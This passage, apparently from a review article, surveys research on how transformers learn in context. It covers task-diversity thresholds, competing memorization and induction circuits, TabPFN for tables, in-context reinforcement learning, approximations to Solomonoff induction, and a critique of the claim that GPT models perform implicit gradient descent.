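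The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 16,000 tasks with eight coefficients to about 65,000 with 32. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the fraction of those tasks that the networks needed shrank rapidly.

These networks learned mappings that were not in their training data, which is the first of the four tests for a general learner. But the new tasks came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. When Raventós and colleagues trained networks on tasks drawn from a Laplace distribution instead, the networks approached the best predictor for that distribution. Past the threshold, a network therefore seems to learn the distribution behind its training tasks and a method suited to it.

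### Bursty data and disappearing abilities

Natural data has other properties that matter besides the number of tasks. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to recognize written characters and varied how the training sequences were put together. Three properties favored learning labels from the context over storing them in the weights:

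- Items came in bursts, as a surname does when it appears ten times in one news story and then not for months.
- There were many classes that each occurred rarely, so storing any one of them brought little benefit.
- The meaning of an item changed between sequences, as the meaning of "she" does, so that only the context could settle it.

The two ways of learning usually competed, but they coexisted in one network when class frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are very common and many are rare. A plausible reason is that common items are worth storing, while rare ones are easier to pick up from context. Word frequencies in natural language are also Zipfian.

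Chan and colleagues found in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks. In the GINC experiment, however, an LSTM learned in context better than any transformer tested, so how much the architecture matters depends on the task.

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for much longer in an identical setting. In-context learning peaked and then disappeared, an effect they called transience, as recall from the weights slowly replaced it. This happened even when the context always contained an example that gave the answer, so the network could have answered without storing anything. The training loss fell throughout, so an engineer watching only the loss would not have noticed the change.

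### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) attributes both the threshold and transience to a trade-off between a predictor's fit to the training data and its complexity. The researchers trained transformers on regression, on a classification problem and on a simpler game of predicting the next ball drawn from an urn based on earlier draws. In all three, the networks moved between a memorizing and a generalizing predictor as the number of tasks and the length of training changed.

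Their model treats a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weights depend on the odds

$$\log\frac{p(\text{memorizing})}{p(\text{generalizing})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

Here $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's training loss is, and $\Delta K$ measures how much more complex it is. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor and used the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its file grows with the number of tasks, while the file for ridge regression stays the same size.

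Early in training $N$ is small, so complexity dominates and the generalizing predictor is favored. The first term then grows until the better fit of the memorizing predictor outweighs its complexity. The two are equal at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the delay before the switch. A bigger pool of tasks increases $\Delta K$ and shrinks $\Delta L$, because the two predictors' answers become more similar. The delay therefore grows faster than the number of tasks, and with enough tasks the switch may never come in practice.

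With three fitted numbers ($\alpha$, $\gamma$ and one inside the complexity term), this model accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the regression networks' predictions. This is a strong result for a theory that doesn't use the networks' weights, but the tests used only sequences from the training tasks and only settings where two predictors account for nearly all of the networks' behavior. Compressed file size is also a crude measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement.

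The model conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' claim that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor. In the urn game, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drifted towards memorizing even with many tasks. On their account, the threshold depends partly on how long researchers train the network.

Both groups found that larger networks can need more varied data before they learn a general procedure. Raventós and colleagues' threshold rose when they made a small transformer deeper or wider, and in the urn game wider networks memorized more. Branwen argued in 2020 that varied data forces a network to learn a general procedure because the network can't store everything. The experiments support that argument at small scale, but they also suggest that enlarging a network without adding variety to its data can favor recall.

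### Two circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the parts of the network responsible for recall and learning. Their training sequences came from a fixed set of Markov chains over ten symbols. Each chain specifies how likely each symbol is to come next, given the current one. After the sequence A B A B A C A, a predictor that uses only the overall frequencies gives A a probability of 4/7. One that uses neighboring pairs gives B 2/3 and C 1/3, because A has been followed twice by B and once by C.

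Two-layer transformers began by predicting from the overall frequencies. What they did next depended on the number of chains:

| Chains in training | Next strategy | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Recall a stored chain | Recall a stored chain |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Count pairs in the prompt | Recall a stored chain |
| More than about 7,000 | Count pairs in the prompt | Count pairs in the prompt |

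The pair-counting circuit is an induction head, a combination of two attention layers that researchers had already found in language models. The first layer copies the preceding symbol into each position. The second finds the positions whose copied symbol matches the current symbol and averages the symbols at those positions. In the example, it finds the three symbols that followed an A. The procedure isn't specific to any chain, so it works on chains the network has never seen.

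The recall circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, encodes each pair of neighboring symbols and averages the codes over the whole sequence. This average is a task vector, a compact description of which chain produced the sequence. A small neural network combines the task vector with the current symbol to look up the stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network predicted according to the second chain, even though the input sequence still came from the first. This swap shows that the network uses the information in the task vector, which a probe can't show.

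The two thresholds have different causes. The lower one depends on whether recall or the induction head develops first. Recall takes longer to develop when there are more chains to store, while the induction head takes about the same time regardless. Whichever circuit gets ahead reduces the error that would have trained the other. Near 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up relying mostly on one circuit or the other, with few in between. When the researchers slowed the induction head's training, the threshold about doubled, and when they sped up recall by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose tenfold.

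The upper threshold seems to be a limit on storage. The time a network took to switch back to recall rose steeply with the number of chains, and extrapolating that trend makes it infinite at about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains each network memorized, put the limit at about 5,000. If so, the drift that Wurgaft and colleagues observed should stop once a network can't store the tasks, and a larger network would keep drifting for longer.

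The task recognition head can support both recall and learning. Gibson and colleagues built a stripped-down network that could only average pair codes and decode the result. When trained on very many chains, with a task vector of at least about 100 numbers (enough for a ten-by-ten table), it predicted unseen chains nearly as well as possible. Finding a task vector inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model is merely recognizing a task. The induction head and the task recognition head work quite differently, but both can produce the same learning from context.

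### The same pattern without learned features

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) reproduced the main pattern with kernel regression, an older method that has no attention and learns no features. It treats the whole prompt as one long list of numbers and predicts the answer from the prompt's similarity to the training prompts, using a measure of similarity that training doesn't change. The pattern can therefore appear without the special internal mechanisms that thresholds and competing circuits suggest a network must build before it can learn in context.

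On the task of Raventós and colleagues, a kernel learns simple terms before complicated ones. With few training prompts, it applies the average training task to every query and ignores the examples. With more, it picks up a term that is approximately proportional to

$$\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

where $x_q$ is the query. This is the same sum that a layer of linear attention computes when it takes one gradient step from zero. It depends on the examples and works for any coefficients, so the kernel now generalizes to new tasks. With still more training prompts, it learns higher-order terms that pull its answers towards particular training tasks. It generalizes first and memorizes later, as in transience.

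Turnbull and Simon conclude that the generalizing predictor is approximately an unfinished version of the memorizing one. The simple terms depend on the mean and spread of the pool of training tasks. The later terms, which memorize, depend on finer details, such as whether the pool is lopsided or has unusually many extreme values. A bell curve has none of this extra structure and a large random sample from one has very little, so there is less to learn in the later terms.

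If this is right, the number of tasks matters only because a larger pool looks more like a bell curve, so a few well-chosen tasks should be enough. For tasks with three coefficients, Turnbull and Simon chose four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so that they averaged zero and spread equally in every direction. A network with fixed random features generalized almost perfectly from these four tasks and had still not memorized them after a billion training prompts.

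They then tested 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks. The number of coefficients, number of examples and noise level matched the main experiment of Raventós and colleagues, where the threshold was above 16,000 tasks. All the transformers first came close to ridge regression. Those with an ordinary random pool then drifted towards memorizing. When the researchers adjusted the pool to remove its fourth-order statistic, which reflects how common extreme values are, the transformer kept generalizing throughout training. Removing only part of this statistic delayed the drift.

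Theories of linear attention are consistent with this. Lu, Letey and colleagues found in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) that the performance gap between training tasks and new tasks starts to fall sharply once there are about as many tasks as coefficients, which would be eight here instead of thousands. Wu, Zou and colleagues proved in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2024) that a single layer of linear attention needs only a small number of tasks. Turnbull and Simon point out that such models can't express the memorizing predictor. A full transformer may therefore need much of its task variety to keep it from memorizing, since far less is enough to teach the regression method.

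The kernel result weakens the common inference that a network has built a special learning circuit if it starts to solve new tasks as its training data becomes more varied, or solves them for a while and then stops. But Gibson and colleagues did find two such circuits in transformers by intervening on the activations. The kernel is also a weaker learner than the transformers of Raventós and colleagues, which closely matched ridge regression. With 16 examples and eight coefficients, the kernel's main generalizing term recovers on average only 64% of each coefficient. The theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and Turnbull and Simon don't claim to have shown the same for language.

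### New regions of a familiar family

Tests on new tasks are more demanding when the tasks come from a part of the task space that training left out. Lampinen and colleagues recommend studying how the ability to learn a new task depends on that task's relationship to the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues did this for regression in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They gave each task ten coefficients whose squares add up to one, so every task is a point on a sphere. They trained the network only on tasks from a cap around one pole, then tested it on tasks from the rest of the sphere.

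When the cap reached less than about 120° from the pole, the networks did better inside it than outside. Beyond 120°, they did about equally well over the whole sphere, even near the opposite pole, at least 55° from the nearest training task. Noisy labels moved this transition to about 135°. A perfect Bayesian learner with the cap as its prior could not have done equally well outside the cap, so these networks again generalized because they did not fit their training distribution exactly.

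In ten dimensions, most of a sphere lies near its equator, so a cap of 120° covers about 94% of it and one of 135° covers over 99%. The networks had therefore seen nearly all of the sphere before they could handle the rest. However, the transition stayed near 120° with only three coefficients, where the cap covers 75% of the sphere, so coverage alone doesn't explain it. Networks with two, three and ten layers switched at the same angle. Some ability to generalize appeared at much smaller angles, from about 45°.

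Specialization also helped when prompts were short. Networks trained on caps of up to about 90° beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside the cap, because training had already narrowed down where the answer was likely to be.

Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks to see how the spread of tasks interacts with their number. Networks trained on too few tasks only memorized them. Those trained on many tasks from a small cap could learn new tasks inside the cap but not outside it, and only those trained on many tasks from a wide one could learn new tasks in both regions. The number of training tasks is therefore not enough to predict how far a network will generalize.

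They saw similar transitions in classification and in regression on very small neural networks, at angles between about 60° and 135°. But they cite work in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks, and on inputs from a different distribution. Even within linear regression, success under one kind of shift doesn't guarantee success under another.

### New kinds of function

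In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of function families. One mixture contained linear functions that used all 20 input entries and sparse linear functions that used only two. The resulting network did about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone. It needed hardly any extra examples to identify the family, which is consistent with the proofs by Bai and colleagues. A network trained on only one family did poorly on the other, although both are linear.

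When a function had about four nonzero coefficients, the mixed network's predictions fell between those of the two specialists, which might have meant that transformers can combine the kinds of function they were trained on to fit new kinds. To test this, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a network on straight lines and cosine waves, then gave it examples of a weighted sum of the two, such as a wave on a slope. The network could fit a line or a wave alone, but its predictions were erratic when both made up a substantial part of the sum. Ordinary least squares, given a straight line and the right cosine as features, would fit such a sum from a handful of points.

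Performance declined more gradually as functions became rarer in training. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network could still predict waves with uncommon frequencies, but its predictions failed at frequencies so extreme that it had almost never seen them.

Training these networks on the component functions was not enough to teach them to add functions together. The failures don't rule out that a transformer could learn to do this, because the networks had only 9.5 million weights and trained on one or two families of functions. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried to repeat the one-dimensional experiments with numbers turned into tokens, as in a language model, but could not get the training loss low enough to draw any conclusions.

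Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, using a GPT-2 model trained on mathematical functions. Given examples of an unfamiliar function, the model behaved as if it were choosing a type of function from its training and fitting it to the examples. If so, even a transformer that ran gradient descent in its activations would search only among the types of function it had trained on.

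They also examined the ability to learn arbitrary labels, like Foo and Bar in the film-review prompt. In their experiments, it appeared only when the rest of the problem matched the training distribution. Many people take this ability as evidence of task learning, but new labels alone may not make a task different from the tasks seen in training.

Azizian and Hasan (2026) prove in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that the obvious remedy, including more unusual tasks in training, has a drawback. They compare light-tailed training distributions, where extreme tasks almost never occur, with heavy-tailed ones, where they occur regularly. A coefficient beyond 5 in either direction occurs about once in 1.7 million draws from a standard bell curve, but about once in 65 draws from a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

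Heavy tails in the distribution of training tasks make it easier for a model to identify the right task from its examples when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. But a limited training set contains only a few of the extreme tasks, chosen largely by chance, so the model's performance on its training data predicts its performance on new data less reliably. The trade-off is worst when training data is scarce. A developer who wants a model to learn unusual tasks from context therefore needs unusual tasks in the training data, and enough data overall to make up for how unevenly they appear.

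## Networks trained on purpose to learn in context

Several groups have built training data to produce a learner that works on as many problems as possible. They change the task from one training sequence to the next, so that recalling old tasks helps little, and then test the frozen network on problems from other sources. Their results indicate roughly how general an in-context learner can be when generality is the goal of training rather than a by-product.

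### Thousands of tasks from one set of images

Images are plentiful, but labeled image datasets that could each serve as a separate task are not. Kirsch and colleagues therefore made many tasks out of one dataset. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and disguised it differently for each task:

$$D^{(k)} = \{(A^{(k)}x_i,\; \rho^{(k)}(y_i))\}$$

Here $A^{(k)}$ is a matrix of random numbers that mixes all the pixels of image $x_i$, and $\rho^{(k)}$ shuffles the ten labels. In one task every 3 might look like one kind of static and have the label 7, while in another it looks like different static and has the label 0. Two images of a 3 still resemble each other after the same mixing, so the network has a pattern to learn, but it can only find out which label goes with that pattern from the examples in the prompt.

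An ordinary transformer took a sequence of such examples as input and predicted each label from the examples before it. For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained a network that takes one image at a time, with no examples to learn from. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size. The transformer behaved the same way until it had enough weights and enough training tasks. It then handled a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including disguises that were not in its training data.

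When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorized them all, and examples in the prompt made no difference. With more training tasks, its predictions improved as it saw more examples, but only on tasks from training. With about 8,192 or more, its predictions also improved on new tasks, even those made from other datasets. This threshold is similar to the one for regression.

The table gives the accuracy on the hundredth example, after 99 labeled ones, for networks trained only on disguised MNIST. Guessing would score 10%.

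| Test data | Transformer | LSTM | Gradient descent on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 74% | 25% | 70% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62% | 28% | 51% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53% | 18% | 38% |
| Random input-label pairs | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| Color photographs (CIFAR10) | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15% | 11% | 10% |

On clothing, the transformer did as well as one trained on disguised clothing, so switching datasets did not hurt its performance. It also beat gradient descent on every real dataset, but the comparison favored the transformer because gradient descent made only one update per example. An engineer with only 99 examples would normally go over them many times. The perfect score on random pairs measures memory. No learner can predict random labels for fresh inputs, so the queries there must repeat or closely resemble earlier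 inputs.

The transformer learned very little about photographs from 99 examples. Kirsch and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR10 to about 45% by passing the images through a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and training the transformer on disguised versions of that network's outputs. A learner that assumes little about its data needs many examples, and prior knowledge of photographs reduces the number needed.

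Judged by the four tests for a general learner, these results are strong evidence that the transformer can learn new mappings and improve with more examples. The evidence on out-of-distribution tasks is more limited, because every dataset involved sorting fixed-size inputs into at most ten classes. Kirsch and colleagues list the fixed input and output sizes as a limitation. They didn't examine which mechanism the transformer used.

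### Memory matters more than the number of weights

The LSTM did badly in the same experiment, and Kirsch and colleagues attributed the difference to memory. Whatever a network learns from its prompt has to fit into its state, the temporary numbers that carry information from the examples to the next prediction. A recurrent network like the LSTM has to store all of this in vectors of fixed length. A transformer keeps keys and values for every token in every layer, so its state grows with the length of the prompt. GPT-3, for example, stores about 2.4 million such numbers per token.

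Kirsch and colleagues varied the state size of several architectures and found that those with similar state sizes learned about equally well from examples, even when their numbers of weights were very different. This may explain why an LSTM could beat every transformer in the GINC experiment. The network in that experiment only had to track which of five concepts it was reading, which takes little memory, whereas learning to classify unfamiliar images requires storing a good deal about each one.

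Training a network to learn in context was difficult. The training loss typically stayed almost flat for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one run, and then dropped sharply. During the plateau the network memorized small quirks of its training data and got slightly worse on new tasks. Adding tasks made the plateau longer, so a run with too many tasks could end before any learning algorithm appeared. Larger batches shortened the plateau. Using the same label order for a fraction of each batch removed it, apparently because the network could memorize something easy first. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that natural language also contains such easy subtasks, which would help language models get past the same plateau.

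### TabPFN, a learner for tables

TabPFN applies the same idea to tables. A typical problem is predicting whether borrowers will repay a loan from columns such as income and age. For about twenty years, the best methods were gradient-boosted decision trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which engineers fit from scratch to each dataset. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to do the fitting itself. Its prompt is a whole dataset with labels for only some rows, and it predicts the missing labels in a single forward pass, without changing its weights.

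The network trained only on synthetic tables. To make one, a program goes through these steps:

1. It draws a random graph in which arrows run from causes to effects.
2. It gives each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts numbers into categories.
3. For each row, it puts random numbers in at the top of the graph and computes everything below, adding noise at every arrow.
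4. It picks some points in the graph as columns and another as the label.
5. It may distort or round the values, or delete some of them, to imitate real data.

In a graph with three points, the first might be a random number, 0.5 in this row. The second is its square plus noise, say 0.27, and the third is "high" whenever the second is above 0.2. If the program uses the last two points as the columns and the first as the label, the network has to infer a cause from its effects, but in the next table the label might be an effect.

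Hollmann and colleagues trained the network on about 100 million such tables, each with its own graph and functions. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. They describe the trained network as approximating the posterior predictive distribution, with the table generator as the prior. Because anyone can read the program that defines this prior, we can say unusually concretely how broad it is.

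Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. On classification, TabPFN averaged 0.94 in 2.8 seconds, without tuning. CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, averaged 0.82 after up to four hours of tuning. On regression the gap was smaller, 0.92 to 0.88. CatBoost did better on some datasets, and they expected conventional methods to do better on larger tables and on functions with many abrupt jumps. Conventional methods are also much faster once fitted. With 10,000 rows of training data, CatBoost labels a new row in 0.0002 seconds, while TabPFN takes 0.2 seconds.

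Later versions raised the size limits. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that now develops the system, the September 2026 version takes up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. It has 220 million weights, compared with about 10 million in the version that Hollmann and colleagues tested. Variants of it rank first on seven benchmarks, including TabArena, a standard benchmark with 89 methods. Researchers also use TabPFN in specialized fields. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies it to materials such as explosives, although the synthetic tables TabPFN was trained on contain no chemistry.

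### Where the synthetic tables fall short

Most benchmarks pick test rows at random, so the test rows resemble those in the prompt. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study by Prior Labs and several universities, compares eleven models on 142 datasets. It also covers grouped data, where the test rows come from a group that doesn't appear in the prompt, such as a new hospital, and temporal data, where they come from a later period. TabPFN-2.6 and two similar networks did best on small tables with random test rows, but conventional trees and neural networks beat them on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows.

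Prior Labs has worked on such data partly by changing the prior. Its *TabPFN-3* (2026) added synthetic tables whose rows depend on time, and tasks whose test rows lie outside the range of the training rows. TabPFN-3.5 added more realistic grouped tables and a wider network. TabPFN-3.5 now leads the benchmark overall and matches the best conventional methods on grouped and temporal tables with up to 100,000 rows. Across all sizes, tuned neural networks are still ahead on grouped, temporal and large data. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the new tables and how much from the new architecture, but a fully general learner would not need each kind of problem added to its training data.

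Tabular foundation models are also weaker on medical data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* concludes that they do no better than older methods. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost beats TabPFN-3 on two sets of intensive-care records, by 0.82 to 0.79 and 0.79 to 0.76, though TabPFN-3 is slightly ahead on several smaller medical datasets.

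Altering 12 of TabPFN-3's 24 layers changed its scores on eight medical datasets by at most 0.003, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer carries out a necessary step of a long iterative algorithm. The last stage of TabPFN-3's classifier is retrieval by design. It averages the labels of the training rows, weighted by how well each row matches the new one. The earlier layers use the table in the prompt to determine what counts as a match. Retrieval is therefore compatible with general learning, as long as the measure of similarity adapts to the data.

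### Learning by trial and error

All the learners so far receive correct answers in their prompts. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to find out for itself which actions earn a reward, and its weights normally change as it does so. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, moved this process into the context. They first trained ordinary agents on many separate tasks and recorded everything that each agent did, from its first clumsy attempts to its eventual success. They then trained one transformer to predict the actions in these records by minimizing

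$$-\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's next action, $o_t$ is what it observes and $h_{t-1}$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards so far. Because the agents kept improving, the transformer can predict the next action well only if it works out what a slightly better agent would do. After training, Laskin and colleagues froze the weights and put the transformer in charge of new tasks, where its own attempts filled the context.

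They tested it in four kinds of environment:

- **Adversarial Bandit:** The agent has 100 tries at ten options with unknown payoffs. In training, the rewarding options were odd-numbered 95% of the time, and in the test they were even-numbered 95% of the time.
- **Dark Room:** The agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal on a 9-by-9 grid. A harder version has a 17-by-17 grid and gives only one reward.
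- **Dark Key-to-Door:** The agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 combinations of positions, and fewer than 2,000 appeared in training.
- **Watermaze:** The agent sees a three-dimensional maze as an image and looks for a hidden platform, which can be anywhere.

The transformer improved by trial and error in all of these environments. In the reversed bandit, it did nearly as well as the algorithm that had produced its training records. In the Dark environments, it matched RL², a meta-learning method trained in them for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13% of RL².

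Laskin and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer only on records of agents that had mastered their tasks. In most environments, this version failed to explore or improve. When they gave both transformers the record of a half-trained agent, the one trained on experts did little better than the record, while the one trained on learning histories kept improving until it was close to optimal. The two differed only in their data, so the ability to learn by trial and error came from training on other agents' learning histories.

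The transformer also learned in fewer steps than the agents it imitated. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of the records, each episode improved more on the one before it, and the transformer learned to improve faster too. This is a small counterexample to the argument that imitation cannot teach continual learning, though it covers only as much learning as fits in a context. The transformer needed two to four complete episodes in its context to learn a near-optimal method. That is at most 200 steps when an episode lasts 50 steps, but up to 40,000 when it lasts 10,000. Laskin and colleagues call this need for long contexts their main limitation.

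### In-context reinforcement learning since 2025

In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) get around the limit by compressing the history. They add a second transformer that condenses old experience into a fixed number of vectors, and they keep recent steps in full. Their system matched the final performance of the original method with a much shorter context. The findings of Kirsch and colleagues on memory suggest that a fixed store should eventually limit how much such a system can learn, although it didn't in these environments.

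Breadth across domains has been harder to achieve than length. *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model on learning histories from several domains, and described scaling beyond toy tasks as an open challenge. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that such models had only a limited ability to handle unseen tasks, and switches to a method that trains the network to predict good actions from a record of experience. In Bayesian terms, the network acts as if it picks a task that fits the evidence so far and chooses good actions for it. After training on hundreds of tasks, it did clearly better on held-out tasks.

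The clearest evidence that a network learned an update rule comes from a much smaller system. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) studies a transformer that carries out SARSA, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The researchers trained the transformer on random decision problems with nine states, then ran it with frozen weights on a 3-by-3 grid with a cliff to avoid. Each forward pass took in 20 steps of experience and produced new estimates, which guided the next 20 steps. After 100 rounds, the agent reached the goal in an average of 4.56 steps, the same as SARSA to two decimals. The best possible average was 4.50.

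The number of layers doesn't limit the number of updates here, because the researchers feed each output back in. The grid was new and far more orderly than the training problems, but like them, it had nine states, so it was an unusual example of a familiar kind of problem.

### Random programs as training data

The broadest training set anyone has proposed is the output of every possible computer program. Solomonoff induction is the Bayesian forecast for this case. It gives a sequence $x$ the probability

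$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal computer and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million. If some program generates the data, the total squared error of these forecasts stays below a limit proportional to the length of the shortest such program, however long the sequence is.

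Nobody can compute this sum, but sampling from the distribution it defines is easy in principle: feed the computer random bits as a program and record the output. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, made training data this way, running random programs in a language with seven instructions, with limits of 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols. Transformers and several kinds of recurrent network then learned to predict the outputs symbol by symbol.

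Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a loose benchmark that Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated from the programs. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. In a separate experiment, the networks trained on random sources in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The largest transformer matched the exact Bayesian predictor for that problem.

The evidence for universality is weaker. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers only on random programs and tested them on 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Accuracy was slightly better than chance. They attribute this transfer to reusable patterns in the data, but note that random programs rarely resemble tasks that people care about. Transformers also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols after training on 256, while LSTMs did better. A general learner should improve as it sees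 more data, but these transformers stopped improving beyond the lengths they had trained on.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a broad prior is enough. An exact Bayesian forecaster pays only about 20 bits for a task with a prior of one in a million, but real networks are approximate. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that the total squared error on a task with prior probability $w$ is at most about

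$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the number of bits per sequence by which the network's training loss exceeds the minimum. With $w$ at one in a million and $\eta$ at only 0.01, the first term is 20 and the second is 10,000. A network can mispredict everything that follows a rare opening at almost no cost to its average loss, because training hardly ever includes that opening. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible, though a particular network may do much better. Averaged over tasks in proportion to their prior, the extra error is only on the order of $\eta$.

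This helps explain how a network can do well on benchmarks and still fail on unusual problems. It also quantifies the benefit of adding rare tasks to the training data. If developers raised the task's share from one in a million to one in a thousand and kept $\eta$ the same, the second term would fall from 10,000 to 10.

Philosophers have raised a more basic objection. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal method's optimality properties. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical survey of the approach, makes the no-free-lunch point that no learning method, Bayesian or otherwise, is universal. A trained network could still be useful across a wide range of problems, which is all that Kirsch and colleagues' definition requires.

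### From designed learners to language models

These systems show that ordinary training can produce a learner that works on real datasets it has never seen and competes with the best conventional methods. A transformer can therefore be a general learner within a broad domain without anyone writing the algorithm by hand.

These results don't show that GPT-3 or its successors contain a general-purpose learning algorithm. The designers of the networks trained to learn in context made recall nearly useless and arranged the training sequences as data to learn from, while a language model can lower its loss a great deal by remembering what recurs in its training text. Much of that text also records finished work rather than the failed attempts before it, which makes it more like the expert records from which Laskin and colleagues' transformer picked up how to act but not how to learn.

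But text does have some of the right properties, including an enormous variety of small tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' in-context abilities could be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, with the advantage that text written by people covers the problems people want solved. To find out which of these tendencies is stronger in models trained on text, researchers need to test those models rather than networks trained on disguised digits or synthetic tables.

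## Circuits found inside pretrained language models

Some researchers have studied how pretrained language models use the examples in a prompt by comparing a prompted model with a copy fine-tuned on the same examples. Others have removed attention heads or copied activations from one run into another, a method called patching.

### The claim that GPT performs gradient descent

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that GPT models learn from prompts by an implicit form of gradient descent. Their argument starts from what happens when gradient descent trains a linear layer. For each example, it adds to the weights the product of an error signal $e_i$ and the input $x_i$. For a new input $q$, the trained layer then gives

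$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)\,q = W_0\,q + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot q)$$

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with the inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues call this correspondence a dual form and apply it in reverse. Without the softmax, a GPT attention layer's attention to the examples has the same effect as a change in the layer's weights. They call the values that produce this change "meta-gradients".

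The reverse reading leaves out an important part of gradient descent, the error term $e_i$, which measures how wrong a prediction was and shrinks to zero as the layer fits the example. In GPT, the value is a fixed linear function of the activations at a token, and the algebra doesn't tie it to any error. The equation also holds for a network with random weights, so the claim depends on the experiments.

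Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its prompt and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples, in the same order and for one pass, changing only the matrices that produce keys and values. The prompted models also got right 86% and 89% of the test items that fine-tuning corrected. Prompting and fine-tuning changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about zero for random changes. The prompted models' attention patterns were also closer to those of the fine-tuned models than to those of the original models.

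The overlap in corrected items is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model scored 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with examples in the prompt. Because prompting with examples was much more accurate than fine-tuning, it would correct many of the same items whatever its mechanism. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, the overlap was 92%, which is about what one would expect from two unrelated methods, given that the prompted model's overall accuracy was 93%. On some other datasets the overlap was well above the overall accuracy, but the items that fine-tuning can correct may be easier.

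### Untrained networks score as well

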